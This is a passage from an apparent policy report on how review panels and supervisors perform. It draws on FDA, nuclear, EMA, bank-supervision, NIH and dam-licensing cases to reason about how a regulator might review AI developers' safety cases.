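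The results for the two larger teams are probably too optimistic, because they hold only if someone outside a field notices a flaw independently of the expert and is prepared to insist on it. A security engineer who doubts the capability tests may defer when the capability specialist says they are fine. If outsiders always defer, three specialists who read the whole case find no more flaws within its parts than three who each read only their own part. More reading also produces more false alarms. If each person who reads the whole case raises a false alarm on 10% of sound cases, the last team blocks 27% of them.

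### Facts that only one reviewer knows

A team may fail to put the facts together even when every member knows something important. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the group together has enough information to choose correctly but each member's own share points to the wrong answer.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person sees two facts for guilt and one for innocence, so all three vote to convict. If they had shared everything they knew, they would have counted three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

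Giving every member a veto would not help here, because no member knows enough to object. The review of the hypothetical licence application could fail in the same way, with the security and safeguards reviewers both wrongly satisfied. At the FAA, the flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds, but the engineers who needed that fact to judge the danger did not.

Groups do badly at these tasks. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, it found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split this way than when every member had all of it. The figure compares two ways of distributing information, so it does not show that groups do worse than individuals. Experimenters also design these tasks so that the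 private facts overturn the shared ones, which may be uncommon in an ordinary review.

The failure occurs partly because people are more likely to mention and repeat what everyone already knows, as *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* explains. Adding members does not reliably solve this. According to the heart-rate study's summary of earlier work, larger groups talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information, but they do not necessarily bring out more private facts or make better decisions. In the study's own groups of three to six people, neither group size nor discussion length significantly affected the result.

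This is a reason for a regulator to make someone responsible for collecting what each reviewer knows, including facts the reviewer considers unimportant. A larger meeting is a poor substitute, because the flight-test staff might never have thought to mention the low-speed change there.

### Judging alone before the discussion

The calculation with shared judgements supports having each reviewer assess a question alone before the group discusses it, a rule that the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used.

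But the rule could backfire if members begin by announcing verdicts. *Quality of group decisions by board members* notes that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion, and so bring out little new information. In the suspect example, a first round of verdicts would produce three votes for guilt and might end the discussion, while written lists of facts and doubts would have brought out the three exonerating facts. The DeepMind reviewers wrote down doubts, which makes their version of the rule safer than an opening vote. Together, these findings suggest asking for facts and doubts first and verdicts only after the discussion, though none of them tests the whole sequence.

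A regulator could also assign someone to argue against the option the group prefers, which is called devil's advocacy. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment in which groups that used it made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. Such conflict would be a bigger problem for reviewers who work together for months than for people who meet once in a laboratory. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the private facts contradict the shared ones more strongly, which is when a review team would need it most.

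## How have panels performed beside specialist review staff?

A regulator can add a panel to a specialist review so that people outside the review team question the team's findings before anyone decides. What the panel can catch depends partly on whether its members read the evidence or hear a summary of it. All four panels in the table are formally advisory. The European Medicines Agency's committee comes closest to deciding, because the European Commission almost always follows its opinion.

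| Panel | What its members see | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher council (FDA) | Briefing papers and a presentation by the review team | A non-binding vote | Normally a division or office director |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (US) | The staff's draft evaluation and parts of the application | A published letter | The NRC |
| Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board (US) | The safety analysis for a launch | A written evaluation | The head of the agency behind the mission, or the President |
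| Medicines committee (EU) | Two teams read the application; other members mainly read the teams' reports | An opinion, by vote if necessary | The European Commission |

### The FDA's voucher council

In June 2025 the FDA announced a faster review for drugs that served national priorities, such as unmet medical needs and domestic manufacturing. It aimed to finish reviews in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. Instead of sending an application to numerous offices, the FDA said it would bring experts from those offices together for a one-day meeting. The meeting would be like a tumour board, where hospital doctors from several specialties discuss a patient's treatment.

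A company could use the process only if the FDA gave it a voucher for a particular drug. The ordinary review division still examined the data and wrote its own recommendation. The process added a council of senior officials, whose rules appear in an FDA staff manual, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026).

The voting members were the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical and scientific officer, that officer's deputy, the directors of the centres for drugs and for biological products, two of the commissioner's advisers, and specialists nominated by the review division. The commissioner chaired the meeting but did not vote on drug approvals. The council shrank when one person held several posts, because each official had only one seat.

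The review team sent background papers three to five days before the meeting, which was held one or two weeks before the target decision date. The team chose the issues to present and gave a preliminary recommendation. Council members then voted on the drug's overall balance of benefit and risk. FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) lists four voting options: favourable, uncertain, unfavourable, or unable to determine. A simple majority of those present set the council's recommendation, and the centre director broke ties. With four options, a vote can end without a majority for any of them, and the manual has no rule for that.

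The centre director then wrote a final recommendation and had to explain it, whether or not the council agreed. The director could therefore vote on the council, break its tie and depart from its advice. The director's recommendation was not binding either. The FDA intended the division or office director to sign the approval as usual, although more senior managers could overrule them.

Council members heard about the issues the review team had selected, so they were unlikely to find a fault in the data that the team had missed. They were better placed to challenge the team's judgement, for example on whether a known risk was acceptable.

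### Fast approvals, but little sign of what the council added

Twelve of the 22 drugs with vouchers had been approved by November 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Some reviews were very fast, with two cancer drugs taking 44 and 55 days from filing, according to Mondaq's *FDA announces public hearing and opportunity to comment on national priority voucher*.

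The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that opposes the programme, reports in its comment *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026) that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the vouchers were announced. This does not show that the FDA missed its target, which is counted from the final application. Individual times ranged from 3 to 189 days, depending largely on how far along each application was when the FDA chose it.

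The council probably did little to speed up the reviews. Companies had to send manufacturing information and draft labelling at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so staff could start early. At least nine of the 22 drugs were also in other expedited or special programmes. Craven (2026) reports in *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program* that, at a public hearing in June, Johnson & Johnson and Merck, which had both received vouchers, praised early and frequent contact with the reviewers.

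Kate Rawson, an editor at the research firm Prevision Policy, made a similar point at an industry meeting that month. She said that without the council, the programme looked like the FDA's existing real-time review of cancer drugs (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA*). In that review, companies submit trial data as they become available.

Fast reviews also took staff away from other work. The Center for Science in the Public Interest cites a press report that the dermatology division had to work only on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. The FDA eventually rejected the drug despite its voucher. The agency was already short of staff. Public Citizen, another consumer group that objects to the programme, counts 3,859 employees lost in 2025 and 473 in 2026.

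The approvals are too recent to show whether the council let through unsafe drugs or stopped any. In May 2026, Makary said that every approval or rejection during his time at the FDA had followed the primary review team's recommendation, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*. He was defending the agency against charges of political interference. If he was right, the council had not changed the decision on any drug by then, though it may have influenced labels or other conditions.

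### Who sat on the council

Critics objected mainly to who took part and how little time they had. In January 2026 the Associated Press reported that some staff thought the programme moved key decisions from career scientists to political leaders. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track* adds that two senior officials declined to sign approvals, amid doubts about who had the legal authority to do so. The deputy chief medical officer, Mallika Mundkur, took over signing. It was only the following month that the FDA stated its goal of having division or office directors sign.

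Sutter (2026) reports, in *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*, that Richard Pazdur, the FDA's former cancer chief, said the firewall between political appointees and drug reviews had been breached. Peter Stein, who led the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, called the two-month timeline almost an insult to the agency's reviewers. He also objected that a high-level discussion gave a say to people who might know little about drug development. Stein lost his job in the mass layoffs of 2025 and may hold a grudge, but the short deadlines and the seats for senior managers are in the FDA's documents.

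The choice of drugs caused further suspicion. The Center for Science in the Public Interest found that companies with White House pricing deals marketed 10 of the 22 drugs, and it could find no stated reason for 13 of the vouchers. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *This Week*, FDA staff had told the news site STAT that political appointees steered vouchers to such companies. These complaints concern which drugs got a fast review and do not show that the council misjudged any of them. However, some officials helped choose the drugs and later voted on them. Someone who has publicly backed a drug as a national priority may find it harder to vote against it.

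Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, wanted to end the agency's voucher programme but said he had seen no direct evidence that politics had affected its decisions. BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'* also quotes supporters who think the FDA should pursue broader national goals. A government spokesman said the programme put "gold standard scientific review" first, and Johnson & Johnson told the June hearing that the FDA had kept its rigorous standard. The company's praise is weak evidence because it had just won an approval through the programme.

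### Three votes on Tzield

The best-documented dispute concerns Tzield, Sanofi's drug for delaying type 1 diabetes. Sanofi wanted to extend its use to patients aged eight and over who had recently reached stage 3, when the body no longer makes enough insulin. The FDA gave the application a voucher in October 2025, although neither Sanofi nor the review division had asked for one.

According to an FDA memo of June 2026, the council discussed the drug on 28 October, 1 April and 8 April, and voted each time. A smaller group of reviewers and senior officials also held a briefing in February, without a vote. The review team recommended approval, and BioSpace reports that the council favoured it too. But Tracy Beth Høeg, by then acting director of the drug centre, objected that the risks, including cancer and reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus, outweighed the benefits.

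On 9 April Høeg told the reviewers that she could not approve the application. The FDA then missed its 21 April deadline so that it could put the question to a public committee of outside advisers. Høeg left the agency in May. Her successor, Michael Davis, read the reviews and consultations, met the team and cancelled the outside committee. The FDA (2026) approved the new use for patients aged 8 to 17 on 12 June, 52 days after the deadline.

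The council's votes did not settle the matter because Høeg, a dissenting member, was also the head of the centre. The director or deputy director of the diabetes division had the formal authority to sign, but Høeg's refusal was enough to stop the approval until she left. A regulator that wants a panel to resolve disagreements would have to say what happens when the most senior member loses the vote.

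Høeg left no written review in the official record, so Davis could not answer her reasoning in detail. Høeg had asked the FDA's drug safety office to examine the reported cancers. The office could not attribute them directly to the drug, but it recommended label changes. Specialists in viral disease and blood cancers separately recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about the virus. Long-term safety studies are still running, and nobody yet knows whether the dispute delayed a safe drug or drew attention to a risk that the reviewers underestimated.

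### Whether the council still exists

Rawson said in June 2026 that the FDA had disbanded the council. An August copy of the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* still describes the council's discussions as part of the process, but it is a poor guide to the council's status because it also describes the 4 June hearing as upcoming.

The other evidence suggests the council has stopped work without being formally abolished. Mondaq's *Will The CNPV Program See Its First Birthday?* quotes Mundkur as writing that council meetings would "no longer be routinely required". The Tzield memo describes the discussions as something the FDA did "before May 2026". Reuters reported in November, citing internal documents, that the council had gone dormant and not vetted the two most recent approvals.

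An FDA spokesperson replied that work under the pilot was continuing, but the statement BioSpace quotes does not mention the council. At about the same time, Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* noted that the agency had said nothing publicly about the programme's status.

### The committee that reviews reactors

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has advised American nuclear regulators since the 1950s. It has at most 15 members, mostly part-time experts with experience in universities, national laboratories or industry. They read the staff's draft evaluation and selected parts of the application, and they question both the staff and the company. The committee then publishes its conclusions in a letter.

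The publication rule arose from an early case in which the regulator overrode the committee's doubts. In June 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, that it did not have enough information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe for the public. The commission did not publish the letter and granted a construction permit two months later. In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law and required it to report publicly on licence applications. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant. The committee had objected that the evidence was incomplete, so the accident does not show that it foresaw this fault.

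A more recent example comes from NuScale, a small reactor whose review the NRC divided among many branches. The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps control the nuclear chain reaction. In some accidents the core would boil the water, and the steam would condense elsewhere and flow back. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the returning water would contain very little of it. If enough of that water entered the core at once, the chain reaction could restart.

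The journalist Adrian Cho reported in *Science* in August 2020 that the committee had identified this weakness at its March meeting. NuScale changed the design so that more boron would mix with the returning water. The committee later warned that operators could still push water with too little boron into the core while trying to recover from an accident.

The committee's work on the behaviour of boron in NuScale's design is a strong example of a panel adding to the staff's review, although the staff had also studied the subject. The committee pursued the problem further, through the reactor's physics, the flow of its cooling water and the actions of its operators. A reviewer responsible for one chapter would have found that harder.

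The committee raised the problem only about five months before the NRC finished a 42-month review. In a March 2026 letter, it discussed reviewing a reactor's whole safety case in parallel with the staff's chapter-by-chapter review. Doing so on NuScale might have let it find the problem while the design was easier to change. But members who start early must read an application that is still changing, and they can't yet use the staff's findings on each chapter.

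The committee may also have less capacity for such work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and to focus its reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". That focus would have covered NuScale's cooling system, but it might not cover a function like MCAS, which Boeing presented as a modification of an existing system.

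### The board that reviews nuclear launches

American spacecraft sometimes carry plutonium, whose heat can be used to generate electricity far from the Sun. In 1964 a navigation satellite failed to reach orbit, and about a kilogram of plutonium burned up in the atmosphere. Under a 1977 presidential directive, the government set up a separate interagency panel for each mission carrying a large amount of nuclear material. Each panel evaluated its mission's safety analysis, partly by doing its own calculations, and the White House decided whether to launch.

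President Trump replaced these temporary panels in August 2019 with a standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Its members come from agencies including NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the departments of Defense and Energy. Unlike the old panels, which were formed anew for each mission, a standing board can use what it learned from one mission when it reviews the next.

The 2019 policy also sorts launches into three tiers by the amount and type of nuclear material and the estimated chance of serious exposure. The head of the agency sponsoring a mission can approve a launch in the lowest tier without the board. The board reviews launches in the two higher tiers, and the President decides whether to approve those in the highest. A launch with radioactive material falls in the highest tier if there is at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that exposes a member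 of the public to more than 250 millisieverts, roughly 80 times what a person receives from natural sources in a year.

The new board judges the quality of the safety analysis and looks for significant gaps, but does not repeat the analysis. The policy also encourages missions to reuse earlier work, which saves effort when a spacecraft resembles its predecessors. As a result, the board depends more on the mission's own calculations than the old panels did.

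The tiers have a similar weakness. If a mission's planners underestimate the chance of a serious exposure, the launch may fall into a lower tier and get less scrutiny. The limit on the amount of radioactive material protects against this, because an agency can measure that amount before launch without knowing how an accident would unfold. A regulator of AI models would struggle more to find such a measure. It could use the amount of computing used in training, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

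The launch record can't show which arrangement works better. Six American spacecraft with plutonium generators have launched since the 1977 directive, from Galileo in 1989 to the Perseverance rover in 2020, and none released plutonium in a launch accident. NASA put the chance of a release on Perseverance's mission at about 1 in 960. At that rate, the chance of any release in six launches would be 0.6%, so a clean record was likely whether or not the panels improved anything.

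### Two teams from different countries

The European Medicines Agency's review of new medicines includes a second reading. Its medicines committee has a member from every EU country and appoints two members to lead each assessment. Each leader draws on a team of specialists, usually from their own country's regulator. During the years covered by the studies below, both teams in the standard procedure assessed the application and wrote separate reports by day 80.

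The other members then commented on the reports and agreed on a joint list of questions for the company by day 120. The committee had until day 210 to give its opinion, not counting the time the company took to answer. It tried to reach a consensus and voted if it could not. Members who disagreed could have their reasons published with the assessment, an option that would have been useful in the Tzield dispute.

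Most members therefore relied on a summary, but the summary came from two groups that had each worked through the evidence. This guards against missed faults much better than a presentation by one team, but it requires twice as many scarce specialists, at least for the first assessment.

At the FDA, reviewers from different disciplines form a single team. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 applications and found that the EMA and FDA reached the same decision on 91% of them at first and on 98% in the end. They disagreed mainly because they drew different conclusions about a drug's effectiveness from the same data, or because the company had sent them different data.

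Much of this agreement could arise by chance, so it doesn't show that both agencies are accurate. If each independently approved 95% of applications, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time. Both also depend on trials run by the company, so they can make the same mistake. And the FDA differs from the European agency in its laws, staff and access to patient-level data, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of a second team.

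The FDA was also faster. *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) found median review times of 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European agency for drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. The European agency's second team may not be the reason for its longer reviews, since both teams assess the application at the same time. The European process also includes rounds of comments from other countries and a final decision by the European Commission.

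Individual disagreements are more informative than the averages. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although one of its two main trials had failed. The European committee recommended refusal that December. The FDA had found the problem too. Its own statisticians objected to the evidence before the approval, but its senior officials gave the problem less weight.

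The European agency has another form of second reading for companies that contest a refusal, in which the committee appoints two new lead members and examines the application again. In July 2024 the committee recommended refusing lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, because of the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after the new leads helped it find a narrower use it could accept, it recommended approval but excluded patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk. Approvals don't normally get a second examination, because companies have no reason to contest them.

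A direct test of the two-team method would compare the teams' separate reports from the first 80 days and count the serious objections that only one team raised. If the second team rarely raised any that the first had missed, a regulator could spend the money on something else. If it often did, a single team reviewing an AI developer's safety case would probably miss serious faults too.

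## How do reviewers' incentives and expertise change their verdicts?

Regulators rarely have two teams judge the same firm and then compare the results, but bank supervision offers similar comparisons. In the United States, federal and state examiners took turns at the same banks under the same rules, and the federal examiners were harsher. When Europe moved its largest banks from national supervisors to a central one, those banks had to treat their loans as riskier. In both cases the stricter reviewers had different incentives and different expertise from the others, so it is hard to say what made them stricter.

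### The same bank under two supervisors

A bank with a state charter answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank is a member of the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it isn't. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which covers the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premium and can block a merger.

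Simply comparing state and federal bank ratings would be misleading, because American banks can choose their charter and so, in part, their supervisor. If risky banks seek out a lenient supervisor, its ratings will reflect both its leniency and the riskier banks it supervises. But a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape led state and federal examiners to take turns at many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used these rotations to study ratings from 1996 to 2010.

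The study compared each bank's ratings from federal examiners with its ratings from state examiners. A fixed schedule determined which examiners came next, so a bank was no more likely to be in trouble when the federal examiners arrived than when the state ones did. Any consistent difference in ratings therefore had to come from the examiners or from how banks reacted to them.

Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners made the rest. The federal share was 73% at banks in the Federal Reserve System, and 69% for downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, which signals at least moderate concern. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen on the federal turn and partly recover on the state turn. The gap between federal and state examiners appeared in all six parts of the rating and was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.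 Reviewers also need discretion to assess much of a safety case, for example when deciding whether a practice exercise resembles a real attack.

The banks were mostly small, and only those already rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal examination, so the measured gap is probably smaller than the real one.

### Were the federal examiners right?

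A stricter examiner is not necessarily more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks recorded more bad loans and held more capital when it was the federal examiners' turn, but their lending grew at the same rate, so the extra strictness did not visibly harm borrowers, at least in the short run. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings also had more bank failures.

For individual banks, a gap one standard deviation wider (a typical amount of variation) raised the chance of later becoming a "problem bank" by about 40%. This suggests that the federal examiners often spotted real weaknesses early. However, a "problem bank" means one that examiners rate 4 or 5, so a strict examiner's later ratings could partly produce this result. Bank failures are a better test, but there were too few to analyse bank by bank.

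Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners had both covered the same bank in every period. Once they alternated, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the stricter examiner had prevailed when both were present. If so, alternating removed that examiner half the time. An AI regulator would risk losing its stricter reviewer in the same way if it saved money by having two offices take turns reviewing a developer's successive models.

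### Why the state examiners were more lenient

State officials might go easy on banks to protect local jobs, or they might lack the skill or money to find problems. The banks might also have captured them, meaning that the officials had drifted towards the interests of the banks they oversee. To tell these explanations apart, Agarwal and colleagues looked at where and when the gap between federal and state ratings was widest. Each change in the first column of the table is one standard deviation, except in the last two rows, which report measures with no clear relation to the gap.

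| Condition in the state | Gap between federal and state ratings |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Less of the budget spent on training | About 10% wider |
| Examiners per bank; budget per dollar of bank assets | No systematic relation |
| Indices of corruption and of official integrity | No relation |

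Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that incentives mattered. State examiners were most lenient in a weak economy, when banks most needed scrutiny. Skill mattered too, since states with better-trained or more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners made no clear difference, so a regulator may gain more from training reviewers than from hiring more of them.

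The evidence against capture is weaker than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues found that the most lenient states were those where few examiners moved into finance, the opposite of what one would expect if examiners were lenient in the hope of a job at a bank. But the researchers also used such moves as a sign of skill, reasoning that banks hire good examiners. If skilled examiners are stricter and those hoping for a bank job are more lenient, a single figure for job moves cannot separate the two effects. The figure also came from CVs on a networking website, which not every examiner uses.

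Agarwal and colleagues found in both versions of their paper that federal examiners downgraded banks far more often than state examiners did. In the first draft (2012), they wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. A year later, they found no support for corruption, including leniency by examiners hoping for industry jobs. The main result deserves more trust than either explanation of the motive.

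### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state officials, responded to the draft in March 2012. CSBS (2012) called the claim of capture unsubstantiated and insulting, and complained that the researchers had never contacted a state regulator.

Its main objection was that state and federal examiners work together. They share findings throughout, often attend the same examinations and usually agree on the final rating of a joint one. They can also change a rating between examinations. The criticism is fair, because the study credits each rating to one agency. But cooperation should make the two agencies' ratings more alike, so it doesn't explain why they differed so consistently. Leaving out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, where joint examinations were common, also did not affect the result.

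CSBS also argued that a harsher rating is not necessarily the correct one, since state examiners know local conditions and can often get a bank to fix a problem without a downgrade. Lenient states had more bank failures, which is some evidence that persuasion worked less well than downgrades. But those states may have had weaker economies to begin with, which could have caused both the leniency and the failures.

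CSBS also objected to the data. It pointed out that 86% of the observations in one table came from banks that the state shared with the FDIC, and that the draft showed the FDIC making more upgrades as well as more downgrades at those banks. In the later version, the FDIC's share of upgrades is 46%, so on those figures the state examiners upgraded more. CSBS had a reputation to defend, but it was right to question the accusation, which the researchers later withdrew.

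The study applies most directly to AI when reviewers depend on the place where the developer is based. A national regulator whose government counts on one AI company for jobs or prestige is in a similar position to a state banking department in a recession. The reviews themselves are less comparable, because bank examiners apply a familiar scale to thousands of similar firms and learn within a few years which of them fail, while reviewers of AI safety cases have few earlier cases to learn from.

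### Europe's move to a central supervisor

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of about 130 of the euro area's largest banks. Smaller banks stayed with national supervisors, and the same rules applied to both. These rules require a bank to hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of its loans. Large banks estimate that riskiness with their own models, which produce a "risk weight" for each loan. The supervisor approves the models and can demand more cautious ones.

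This is closer to reviewing a safety case than an ordinary bank examination is, because the bank writes an argument about its own risk and the supervisor decides whether to believe it.

Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 43 German banks, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision. They looked at companies that borrowed from at least one bank that moved and one that stayed, so any decline in a company's finances should have led both banks to report more risk. The banks under the ECB raised their risk weights by 7.1 percentage points relative to the others, for the same borrower at the same time. Losses on those loans did not change, so the banks had probably not started making riskier loans.

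The national supervisors had been favouring large banks. Before supervision moved to the ECB, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks did for the same borrower, even though the large banks lost slightly more on those loans. The difference in risk weights disappeared under the ECB.

The banks that moved were much larger, which could still distort the comparison, so Haselmann and colleagues also compared banks of similar size and complexity within the ECB's system. The ECB supervises each bank through a joint team, whose head cannot come from the bank's home country. If the bank has a substantial presence elsewhere in the euro area, supervisors from those countries join the team. Banks whose teams had a smaller share of local staff reported risk weights roughly two points higher. The teams were not assigned at random, but the pattern fits the main result.

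The new supervisors seem to have known less about the banks. Haselmann and colleagues measured how well the banks' models ranked borrowers by their chance of default, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For banks that stayed with the national supervisor, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.58. For the largest banks under the ECB, it fell from 0.63 to 0.61. Those banks' estimates also varied less between borrowers than before, which suggests that the ECB asked for caution on all borrowers and did less to help banks tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

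This loss of information is less certain than the rise in risk weights, because the scores measure the banks' models and are only indirect evidence of what the supervisors knew. The large banks' models also remained slightly better than the small banks' after the change. If the loss was real, the change involved the familiar tradeoff of fewer false acceptances for more false rejections.

Haselmann and colleagues disagree with Agarwal and colleagues about why supervisors were lenient. Haselmann's group found that national supervisors had favoured large banks but not troubled ones. They took this as a sign of self-interest rather than concern for the local economy, since large banks can offer better jobs and spend more on lobbying. But large banks also employ more people and lend more, so an official worried about the economy might favour them too. Neither group observed motives directly, so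 it is safer to conclude only that supervisors closer to the banks were more lenient, which both groups found.

Resources probably don't explain the ECB's strictness, because it was badly short of staff at first. It filled the teams for smaller and simpler banks almost entirely with national supervisors. When Haselmann and colleagues excluded those banks, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1, which again links strictness to having outsiders on the team.

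The ECB's joint teams are meant to combine independence with local knowledge. An ECB paper on supervision acknowledges that the central system still relies crucially on local supervisors' expertise, and recommends aligning the incentives of central and national staff more closely. An AI regulator could copy the basic idea by choosing a lead reviewer who has no history with the developer and adding staff who know the developer's systems well.

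Strict review of some firms can also push risk towards others. After the ECB took over supervision of some banks, they cut their lending to the same company by about 10% relative to banks that national supervisors still oversaw, and risky lending moved to the nationally supervised banks. If a regulator licensed only the largest AI developers, some dangerous uses might move to smaller ones.

### Experts who favour their own field

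Reviewers can be partial to a line of work as well as to a firm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of scientists to score applications for research grants. The scientists best able to judge an application often work on the same questions as the applicant, and may want their own field funded.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) separated the effects of reviewers' expertise and bias. She treated an applicant as close to a reviewer's field if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. She then compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones. The paper's online appendix reports that these applicants were of statistically similar quality, so if those cited by more permanent members still did better, the likely reason was favouritism.

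Li found that the committee was better at telling strong applications from weak ones when influential members knew the field. Reviewers were better informed about work in their own area, but also biased towards it. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could lead to worse decisions.

A specialist who excuses some flaws because they believe in the developer's method can still stop more flawed safety cases than an impartial outsider. Suppose, using the invented error rates from earlier, that the specialist notices 70% of fatal flaws and the outsider notices 40%. The specialist then stops more flawed cases as long as they excuse fewer than about 43% of the flaws they notice.

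Li's result depends on her measure of a good decision, which was the publications and citations that followed. A poor grant mostly wastes money, whereas approving an unsafe AI model could do far more harm than rejecting a safe one. A bias towards approval would therefore do more harm in AI licensing than it does at the NIH. The specialists most likely to review an AI safety case may also have invented the tests it relies on.

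The study covers only the immediate effect on funding decisions. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li adds that researchers who expect a biased committee may put less effort into their work and their applications. The American Economic Association's summary of the study quotes her concern that students may avoid a field that looks like a club. Similarly, an AI developer might avoid a sound but unfamiliar safety method because it expects reviewers to prefer their own methods.

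Other evidence suggests that experts can be harsher on work close to their own. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in the journal *PLOS ONE* in which the most severe critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. The two findings are compatible, because an expert may see more faults in a proposal and still think its subject deserves the money. This is a reason to have specialists list the faults they find and let someone without a stake in the method judge how much those faults matter.

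### Giving other agencies a say over dams

A regulator can also change a verdict by giving influence to people with a different job. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses American dams that the federal government does not own, for up to 50 years at a time. For most of their history, FERC and its predecessor had "uncompromising authority" over these projects (O'Connor, 1993, *Will the Commission's Hydropower Program Revive in the '90s*), and critics complained that they neglected rivers and fish.

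In 1986 Congress responded with the Electric Consumers Protection Act, partly to make FERC take environmental issues seriously, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Federal Power Act*. FERC now had to weigh these issues equally with power generation. It also had to accept the conditions that fish and wildlife agencies recommended, unless it found those conditions inconsistent with the purposes of the Federal Power Act.

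Some agencies have the stronger power to set terms of a dam's licence. According to the Natural Heritage Institute, when a dam occupies a national forest or other federal reservation, FERC must include whatever conditions the agency in charge considers necessary to protect the land. FERC must also require any fish passages that the Interior or Commerce department prescribes. Each agency controls the part of the licence within its field but does not vote on the licence as a whole.

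In *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2005) used the 1986 reform to study how Congress can get an agency to carry out a duty it has neglected. They concluded that other agencies can supply the pressure by acting much like lobbyists. O'Connor disliked the reform, but he gives some support to the view that it had an effect. He read a 1992 court ruling as an instruction to FERC to come out of the "wood shed" and act as the central licensing authority again, which implies that the commission had become much less assertive.

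Expertise probably explains little of this effect, because the wildlife agencies already knew about fish before 1986 and FERC could have asked them. The law required FERC to give their advice more weight. But Congress gave FERC a new environmental duty at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of that duty from the agencies' influence.

The power to set conditions also creates disputes. When a dam is licensed, an agency concerned only with fish has little reason to worry about the cost of electricity. GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010) examined a 2005 law that lets the parties to a dam licence challenge agencies' conditions by requesting a hearing on disputed facts or proposing alternatives.

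An AI regulator could use the same approach for the invented licence application by letting a national cybersecurity agency set binding conditions on how the developer protects its model's weights. This would stop a lead reviewer with other priorities from ignoring the agency's advice. The approach works less well for checking whether the parts of a safety case fit together. Agencies can check a dam's turbine and fish ladder separately, but separate conditions on security and safeguards would not reveal that those two parts of a safety case assumed different attackers.

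### Supervisors who work inside the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks and keeps teams of examiners in their offices. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim's internal 2009 report drew on interviews with the staff.

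Many of them described a culture that discouraged disagreement. Examiners deferred to the banks, so they looked for problems and followed them up less forcefully. They were reluctant to speak up in front of their managers, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee said they saw regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

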